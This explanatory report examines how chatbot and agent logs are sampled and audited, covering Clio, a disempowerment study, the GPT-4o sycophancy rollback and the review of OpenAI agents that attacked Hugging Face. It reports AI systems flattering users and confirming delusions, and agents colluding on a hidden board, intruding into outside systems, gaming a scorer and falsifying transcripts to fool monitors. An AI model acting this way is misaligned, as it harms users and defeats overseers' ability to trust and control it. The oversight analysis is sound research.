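| 20 million | 200 | ±14% |
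| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% |

A sample of 20 million conversations is enough to estimate one overall rate. Expanding it to 1.4 billion would have exposed seventy times as many conversations for a small gain in precision. The publishers had a better case for a larger sample if they wanted to break the results down, for example by newspaper. With ten newspapers and 20 relevant conversations per newspaper, the margin of error for each would be about ±44%.

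Finding no copying in the 20 million random conversations would also have been informative. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that the sample contains no instance is about *e* to the power of −20,000,000*r*. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 in 20 million, or 1 in 6.7 million, so finding none would put the rate below that with 95% confidence. An archive of 20 billion conversations could still contain up to 3,000 instances.

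These calculations assume that the sample is random and that the search recognises every instance in it. Each way of examining a huge log has its own weaknesses:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Nobody has to know in advance what will matter | Private chats stay in storage, and someone still has to search them |
| Draw a random sample | Gives a rate for the whole archive, with a known margin | Misses very rare events, and exposes many unrelated conversations |
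| Search by keyword | Finds rare items cheaply and exposes few conversations | Finds only what the searcher thought to look for |

The methods also work together. The May 2025 order preserved logs so that a later sample could be less biased, and OpenAI's expert must have used some kind of search to find 24 outputs among 20 million chats.

### Why copying is easier to find than framing

Copied text has an original, so a program can look for it without understanding it. Suppose a newspaper published this sentence:

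> Mayor Ruth Alvarez closed the ferry terminal on Tuesday after nine years of losses.

The example sentence has 14 words, which form ten overlapping runs of five words, starting with "Mayor Ruth Alvarez closed the". An exact copy in a chat would match all ten. If ChatGPT replaced "terminal" with "port", five would still match. A paraphrase such as "The mayor shut the loss-making ferry terminal this week" would match none. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), but a program can index the runs from all of them and check each conversation against the index.

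De-identification interferes with this search because news articles are full of names. If the scrubbing replaced "Ruth Alvarez" with a placeholder, three of the ten runs would disappear. If the alleged 19 billion redactions were all in the 20 million conversations, each conversation would contain an average of 950, and much of the copied text might no longer match.

Reviewers can't check framing by matching ChatGPT's output against an original text. Asked about the ferry, ChatGPT could write that the mayor "ended nine years of losses" or that she "cut off the island's commuters". Both could be accurate without repeating a phrase from any article. A reviewer can call one slanted only by comparing it with what else ChatGPT could have written.

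A keyword search can help only if a reviewer already suspects a particular slant, such as the mortgage chatbot's failure to mention the early repayment charge. The reviewer also needs all the answers on the subject, not just those that match a suspicious phrase.

OpenAI's proposal would therefore have helped in finding copied text but not in studying framing. It would have released perhaps a thousand conversations containing the publishers' text and withheld the ordinary answers in which any general slant would appear. The full sample is far more useful for studying framing, although the protective order allows its use only in the lawsuit.

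Detecting a common slant doesn't require a very large sample. A reviewer needs about 400 answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between them, such as 45% and 55% recommending a fixed-rate mortgage. If one conversation in 10,000 were about mortgages, the 20 million conversations would include 2,000 of them. Judging the answers is harder than finding identical passages, which a program can do, because a person or a classifier has to decide whether each answer leans towards the fixed rate.

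De-identification could also hide bias that depends on who the user is. If ChatGPT recommended cheaper houses to people with foreign names, a reviewer would need the names to discover it, but names are among the first details that de-identification removes.

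## How developers read their users' conversations

A chatbot's developer holds its users' conversations, but it can't employ enough people to read them all, and users expect some privacy even from the company. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a method that leaves most of the reading to a language model. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) called it Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", and also intended it to spare staff from reading repetitive and sometimes distressing material.

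### How Clio works

Clio turns a large sample of conversations into short descriptions of groups:

1. **Summarise.** Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and has instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. **Group.** Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
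3. **Drop small groups.** A group must contain a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of accounts, so one heavy user can't form a group alone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few.
4. **Describe.** Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a description. A further check by Claude removes any group whose description still contains private information.
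5. **Explore.** Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, and staff browse them on a map. They can colour the map by language, for example, to see which topics are common in Japanese.

Tamkin and colleagues demonstrate the steps on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio placed the request in a group about social media captions, under a broad heading on digital marketing. An analyst would see the headings and the size of the group, but not the user's message.

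A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, processing the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case would cost less than $10,000.

The researchers checked the steps by hand. The summaries were accurate for 96% of 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety software had flagged. Most failures were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some out. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

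To test privacy, the researchers had Claude look for identifying details in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found them in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. They can't guarantee privacy mathematically, because the descriptions are free text.

### What the summaries leave out

What staff can learn from the groups depends on the question asked in the first step. For their survey of how people use Claude, Tamkin and colleagues asked what task the user wanted done. If a bank asked that about its mortgage chatbot's log, it might get a large group called "Compare fixed and variable rates". Staff couldn't tell from the title that most of the answers left out the early repayment charge, because the summaries would describe the customers' requests and not the chatbot's answers.

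The bank could instead ask which risks each answer mentions. The group for the repayment charge would then be very small or missing, which would reveal the omission. The question is open enough to work even if nobody suspects a problem with the charge, but someone has to think of asking about the answers.

Reading conversations in bulk has revealed patterns that aren't visible in any single one. In one run, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and banned it. The suspicious pattern was in the users' requests, so the case doesn't show that Clio can detect a slant in Claude's answers.

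When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work of this kind, it keeps the small groups, skips the privacy check on the descriptions and can trace results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see the results. Tamkin and colleagues still treat the groups as leads for further investigation. Clio isn't suited to finding a single extreme case, and it can't prove that a pattern is absent.

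### Outside researchers and Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 the company let three outside groups design their own studies: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic says its contracts let it review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people break its rules. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

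The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Because so much of the work is consequential, it is more important to know whether Claude's answers favor one side.

The outside groups saw only categories and percentages. Badly worded questions can put conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to test theirs on WildChat, which people use more casually than Claude. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data.

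OpenAI's offer to give the publishers classifier results without the conversations had the same weakness. The pilot lets outsiders choose the questions, which makes them more independent, but they still depend on Claude's reading of the text.

### What counts as disempowerment

The most ambitious published use of the method so far concerns influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might leave users less able to judge and act for themselves. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

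- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- the person's value judgments are not authentically their own
- the person's actions don't fit their values

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is scrubland, when endangered species live there. It could pressure them into believing that economic needs should come first. Or the person could know the facts and value the forest, but the public comment they ask the chatbot to write could fail to express their position.

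A log rarely contains a user's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the possibility that a conversation has one of these effects. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and knows more than the patient. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The two upper levels look roughly like this:

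| Potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

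They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependency, and vulnerability (such as a mental health crisis).

Framing fits best under biased information, but the classifier rates each conversation separately. If Claude slightly favoured fixed-rate mortgages in thousands of conversations, the classifier could reasonably rate each one "none", and the total would still be zero.

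### How the classifiers compared with a person

The main sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which users showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated them on all seven scales and described the behaviour it found. The researchers grouped these descriptions as in Clio.

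To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on the same scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. The model's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%.

The second figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the person's rating unless the person chose "severe". One-level mistakes also matter a great deal because the study's most prominent rates count only severe cases. With only one human rater, there is no way to tell how often two people would have agreed.

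The researchers tested the first filter on another 5,000 conversations by running the full classifiers on all of them. The filter would have removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale, so the study probably missed some cases at that stage.

### How often severe cases appeared

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. They estimate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential for value judgment distortion and for action distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

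The risk varied by topic. When the researchers included moderate cases, roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those about health had some disempowerment potential. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

In some of the severe cases, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to support users' claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Reality distortion most often came from sycophancy (agreement or flattery meant to please the user), which users often asked for. Claude seldom invented facts.

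The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had actually happened. Signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and many of them had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. The classifiers found no actual distortion of value judgments.

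Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but it assumes that false alarms are rare, and the researchers had only a handful of positive examples to check these classifiers against.

The researchers also warn that a single conversation shows little of a person's life. Suppose a user asks Claude to write a break-up message. If the user made the decision months ago, Claude has only helped with the wording. If the user has asked in twenty separate chats whether to leave, each chat may look harmless, but together they would suggest dependence. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell these two users apart.

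In its announcement of the study, Anthropic says that Claude's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The study doesn't establish this, because its scales measure potential harm, not benefit. Even if few cases were severe, many conversations could have done users neither good nor harm.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is a true case, and a classifier reads a million conversations. It catches 90% of the true cases, a share known as its recall, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The results would be:

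- Of the 1,000 true cases, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 999,000 other conversations, it flags 9,990.
- Of all 10,890 flags, 900 are right, which is about 8%.

That 8% is the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. It is low because there are 999 ordinary conversations for every true case. A developer that published the share of flagged conversations as its rate of harm would report 1.1% when the true rate was 0.1%.

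The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of true cases in the material. If 8 conversations in 100 were true cases, the same classifier would correctly flag 72,000 conversations and wrongly flag 9,200, so 89% of its flags would be right. A developer can therefore trust individual flags more if it searches only topics where the problem is common.

The disempowerment study's 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. These came from the 110,233 that passed the first filter, so if Opus had wrongly rated just 1% of that group as severe, the errors would almost equal the reported total. A check on 50 conversations can't rule this out, because even if it found no such errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

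Opus probably rarely mistakes a harmless chat for a severe case, but it could more easily mistake a moderate case for a severe one. The study's descriptions of reality distortion cover 7,200 conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe. If Opus rated about a sixth of these one level too high, that would also account for the severe total, though mistakes in the other direction would offset some of the excess.

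The researchers found one clear set of false alarms in their results, in which the classifier for users who treat Claude as an authority flagged users who did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master". The researchers advise readers not to treat the study's rates as precise, which seems right. The evidence is good enough to conclude that severe cases occur, but too weak to distinguish a rate of 0.076% from half that.

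### Adding a second reviewer

A developer can improve precision by having a second reviewer check the flagged conversations. Suppose the second reviewer also catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. It would confirm 810 of the 900 true cases and only about 100 of the 9,990 false alarms. Precision would rise from 8% to 89%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

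The improvement depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. Two classifiers might both take a novelist's notes about a character under surveillance for a real delusion. In the last two rows of this table, the second classifier repeats some of the first one's false alarms and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| Review | True cases flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
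| One classifier | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Second classifier, unrelated mistakes | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Second classifier repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 810 | 1,089 | 43% |
| Second classifier repeats half of the false alarms | 810 | 5,045 | 14% |

People could do the second review instead. At one minute per conversation, one person could read the 10,890 flagged conversations in about 180 hours, whereas reading the full million would take more than eight years of full-time work. But staff would then be reading private conversations, which Clio's designers wanted to avoid.

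A second reviewer receives only the conversations that the first one flagged, so it cannot recover the 100 true cases that the first one missed. Those cases make up about 1 in 9,900 of the 989,110 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain none.

### When Claude reviews Claude

In the disempowerment study, Claude models took part in the conversations, filtered them, rated them and described the results. Opus 4.5 accounted for about 13% of Claude's use that week, so it rated some of its own conversations.

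Related models can have the same blind spots. Suppose Anthropic had trained all its models to treat warm agreement as good manners. Claude would agree too readily with its users, and Opus would not flag this when it rated the conversations. The company would see few flags and might conclude that its chatbot rarely flatters anyone.

The test of the first filter has this weakness too, because it compares Haiku's decisions with Opus's ratings. If both models overlooked a kind of harm, their agreement would count as a success. The only independent check on the ratings is the 50 conversations that a person rated, which are too few to reveal a rare kind of harm that Opus overlooked.

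Clio provides some evidence of a trait shared by the model that writes conversations and the model that sorts them. When Tamkin and colleagues repeated their test with invented conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. They think this was partly because Claude was evasive both when it wrote the conversations, which made them poorer examples, and when it sorted them.

When Sharma and colleagues used Opus to grade individual answers, it sometimes gave different grades to two answers with the same advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot that learned to add this phrase could get better grades without influencing its users any less.

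Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate set of ratings by Claude. They found that the classifiers wrongly flagged CV advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method reveals mistakes only where the two reviewers disagree, so it would not have exposed a kind of harm that both overlooked.

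A model from another company would be a better second reviewer, though it may have been trained on much of the same text. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so other developers can run the same classifiers on conversations with their own chatbots. The best check would be to get users' permission and have several people rate a few thousand conversations, including many that the classifiers labeled harmless.

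### Rising rates and approving users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers couldn't use them to study changes over a year. Instead, they classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. These conversations ran from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase. The researchers don't attribute the increase to the new models, partly because the rates rose over several months rather than jumping on the release date.

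A change in topics can't explain the whole increase either. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

Better models could raise the share of rated conversations that have disempowerment potential without any additional harm. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 600 they complain about faulty code, and 30 others have disempowerment potential, which is 3% of the total. A year later, a better model has halved the complaints about code, so users rate only 700 conversations. There are still 30 with disempowerment potential, but they now make up 4.3%.

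For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only when users had already acted or judged against their own values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

Users rate the whole conversation, so they may have liked Claude's warmth or quick answer rather than the distortion. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious Claude. But the result means that a developer can't rely on low ratings to reveal this kind of harm.

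High ratings also matter because developers use human preferences in training. A preference model is trained to predict which answers people will prefer, and training then favours the answers it scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Training with this model would probably not have made the problem much worse, but wouldn't have corrected it.

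### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the model encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw no clear warning of this in its usage data.

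The update combined several changes to the model's training. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so training favoured the kinds of answers users liked. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different users. Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI's standard tests, including those on behaviour, also looked good. The company doesn't give figures for any of these results.

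Some of OpenAI's expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy in this round, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between vague doubts from a few experts and favourable numbers from users. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

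OpenAI did not test its models for sycophancy before a launch. Its researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The A/B test was a counterfactual comparison, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can raise that score. Measuring a different outcome, such as whether users became more certain of a false belief, might have revealed the problem.

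OpenAI made matters worse by training the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then treating users' approval as evidence that the training had worked. If users tend to reward flattery, both the training and the check will favour it. Having Claude review Claude carries a similar risk, even though the judges in OpenAI's case were human.

Most users also rated the response they had just read. In its first explanation, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy praise for a business plan at first but regret it a year later, long after the A/B test has ended.

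Once everyone had the ChatGPT update, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to user complaints.

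OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers.

A developer can test for this change before a launch by reusing old conversations. It could take 400 logged messages in which users propose something unwise, such as quitting a job on a whim, and have the old and new versions answer each one. Human reviewers who don't know which version wrote each answer could count the answers that endorse the plan. If the old version endorsed 20% of the plans and the new one 35%, the developer would have clear evidence of a shift, even though any single answer might pass as friendly encouragement. To learn whether the endorsements changed anyone's mind, the developer would have to measure users' views before and after they read the answers, as researchers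 do in political persuasion trials.

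## The outside review of OpenAI's agent logs after the Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands on a computer and reading the results, sometimes for days. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's logs contained detailed evidence from the start, but the company took nine days to connect its agents to the attack. Three outside researchers then had six days to review the logs, which were partly false and far too long for them to read in full.

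### Two months of unread records

OpenAI kept a transcript of each agent's work. It contained the agent's commands, the results and its chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. The agents also created a record of their own. They weren't supposed to communicate, but they left each other notes in a shared software service, which became an improvised message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

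| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message |
| Late May | An internal team notices activity on the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, and they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the service, which clears the board |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
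| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Agents had been leaving each other messages on a board for 60 days when the attack began, and OpenAI staff had come across the messages at least twice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

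No one was reading the agents' reasoning as they wrote it. OpenAI had software that monitored chains of thought, but used it mainly for agents that wrote code for its staff, not for those in research tests. It has since extended the monitoring, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve how its monitors catch this kind of behaviour. Staff had also left the test running after receiving an alert on 27 June. Under a new rule, they should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

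OpenAI took even longer to learn that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme. The agents accessed it on 18 June, and the company found out in August, at least 44 days later. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim had already gone public and could confirm that stolen credentials in the agents' files were its own.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the outside review in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the reviewers about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

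OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover the message boards in May, the agents' later activity on OpenAI's systems or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The review therefore can't explain why staff didn't act sooner.

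The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide, though it gave them unredacted transcripts and let them question nine of its researchers. The reviewers couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the reviewers' private report contained more than a hundred. The reviewers say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future when making some drafting decisions. They stand by their findings, but reviewers who need the company's goodwill to be given access again have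 a reason to soften their criticism.

### Testing whether the logs were complete

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, selected mostly by searching for signs of the attack. To find out what this selection missed, the reviewers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

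For the last visit, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts from the test that mentioned the board's location, some of which the reviewers already had. This time the reviewers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more. With one author missing out of 100, agents outside the collection could still have written up to about 5% of the messages, at 95% confidence. Many transcripts also lacked small sections, so the reviewers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

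This test was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, like the agent's log and the mail gateway's in the earlier missing-email example. The fuller collection also changed the findings, because the reviewers learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The report would have missed this if the review had ended after the two days originally planned.

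The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them from commands that happened to return the current time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time, but the worst was about nine hours off.

### What people read and what a model read

The board's data consisted of 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Once reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were much longer, many of them millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

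The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It rated what it found from 1 to 5 and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The three reviewers read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts, usually those the model had selected. They didn't have time to read much of the analysis from some of the searches.

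The model made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Classifiers are often wrong about rare events, and when the model searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, only three to six of its ten results were correct.

The model also tended to describe events from the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had another copy of the model look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The reviewers didn't find an outright lie from either copy, but the summary was still misleading. They noticed the slant in this case but couldn't check most summaries against the full transcripts.

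GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it sometimes judged copies of itself, as Claude did in the disempowerment study. The reviewers saw no sign that it lied to protect those copies, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model instead would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's model process its transcripts.

### False entries in the transcripts

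The agents believed that a program would check their transcripts for cheating. Some of them found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries of this kind. All the false entries the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. The reviewers could have missed a more careful forgery.

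OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding. OpenAI may mean that no agent edited a transcript afterwards, since in the cases the reviewers found, the logging software correctly recorded a false result. Tamper-evident storage wouldn't have helped, because it would have preserved the same false result.

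### How firmly the logs establish a motive

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) gave much the same explanation eight days later. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

In the test, each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would disqualify a flag obtained this way.

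To study the agents' motives, the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 were labeled as interested in both. It also assigned each agent a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

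This is weak evidence for ranking the motives. The reviewers had no time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. If the model had wrongly assigned 15 of the 60 agents to the scorer instead of to solutions, the two groups would be equal in size. The 100 agents had also joined an attack that was already under way, and the agents that started it may have had other motives.

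The agents' actions are better evidence of their motives. The agents could already calculate the flags before the attack, so they had little reason to continue if they only wanted the right answers. OpenAI accepts in its August summary that thoughts about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the correct flag, although it still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. The scorer did not in fact check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

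The agents' written reasoning may also differ from what caused their actions, because a model can write a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. This can happen even when the reasoning isn't meant to deceive, and in this case it probably wasn't. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and the reviewers found no sign that they had altered their reasoning to fool the scorer.

A counterfactual comparison would be more convincing than the reasons the agents wrote down. The reviewers couldn't give the same agents the scorer's code to see whether they still attacked outside systems, because the main model was no longer available. OpenAI ran a related experiment on the effect of instructions. Using the system prompt and software from its coding product could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its usual level. The result is preliminary,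 but it doesn't depend on the agents' stated reasons.

The logs are good evidence that the agents cared about the scorer, but much weaker evidence that this was the main motive for most of them.

### Influence between agents

Unlike most chatbot logs, the agents' transcripts contain the reader's thoughts about a message as well as the message itself, so the reviewers could follow a message from its author to its readers and see what the readers did next. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed its behaviour.

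One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent's reasoning shows that it was reluctant but decided to keep the promise ("We'll honor"). In another case, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset. It dropped the idea after one of them objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

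These records are much better evidence of persuasion than the mortgage customer's signature, but they still don't show what the reader would have done without the message. The reluctant agent had also considered its own poor chances, so it might have gone ahead anyway. The reviewers aren't certain that it ran the experiment.

### Who may read such logs in future

In July, METR called for fuller investigations that would also examine whether training had caused the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that these could take weeks or months. Two newer arrangements could involve outsiders more regularly. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Illinois will require yearly audits of AI developers from 2028.

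Working inside a company doesn't guarantee evaluators access to raw logs, and neither does a legal requirement for audits. The promise to embed evaluators is voluntary, so a company can narrow or withdraw it. Even while working on OpenAI's premises, METR's reviewers at one point had only 80 transcripts. An audit required by law is harder to avoid, but unless the company must also hand over the logs, auditors can base their work on policies, summaries and interviews.

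Yearly audits also depend on how long developers keep their logs. If a developer deleted its agents' logs after six months, the minimum retention period the EU sets for high-risk systems, a yearly auditor would find half of the year's logs gone. Embedded evaluators could read logs within days. But they would have needed permission to search logs from the research tests to notice the message board in May, and OpenAI's own monitoring mostly didn't cover those tests.

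## Political persuasion trials that kept the transcripts

The transcripts of OpenAI's agents show how readers reacted to a message, but not what those readers would have done without it. In political persuasion trials, researchers also keep the text of each conversation, but they ask participants for their views before and after it and compare the results with those of a control group. The trials therefore give some idea of how much a reviewer could learn about influence from the text alone.

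### Three experiments on British political opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on adults in the UK. The researchers recruited 42,357 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. The paper's total of 76,977 participants counts each person once for every experiment they joined.

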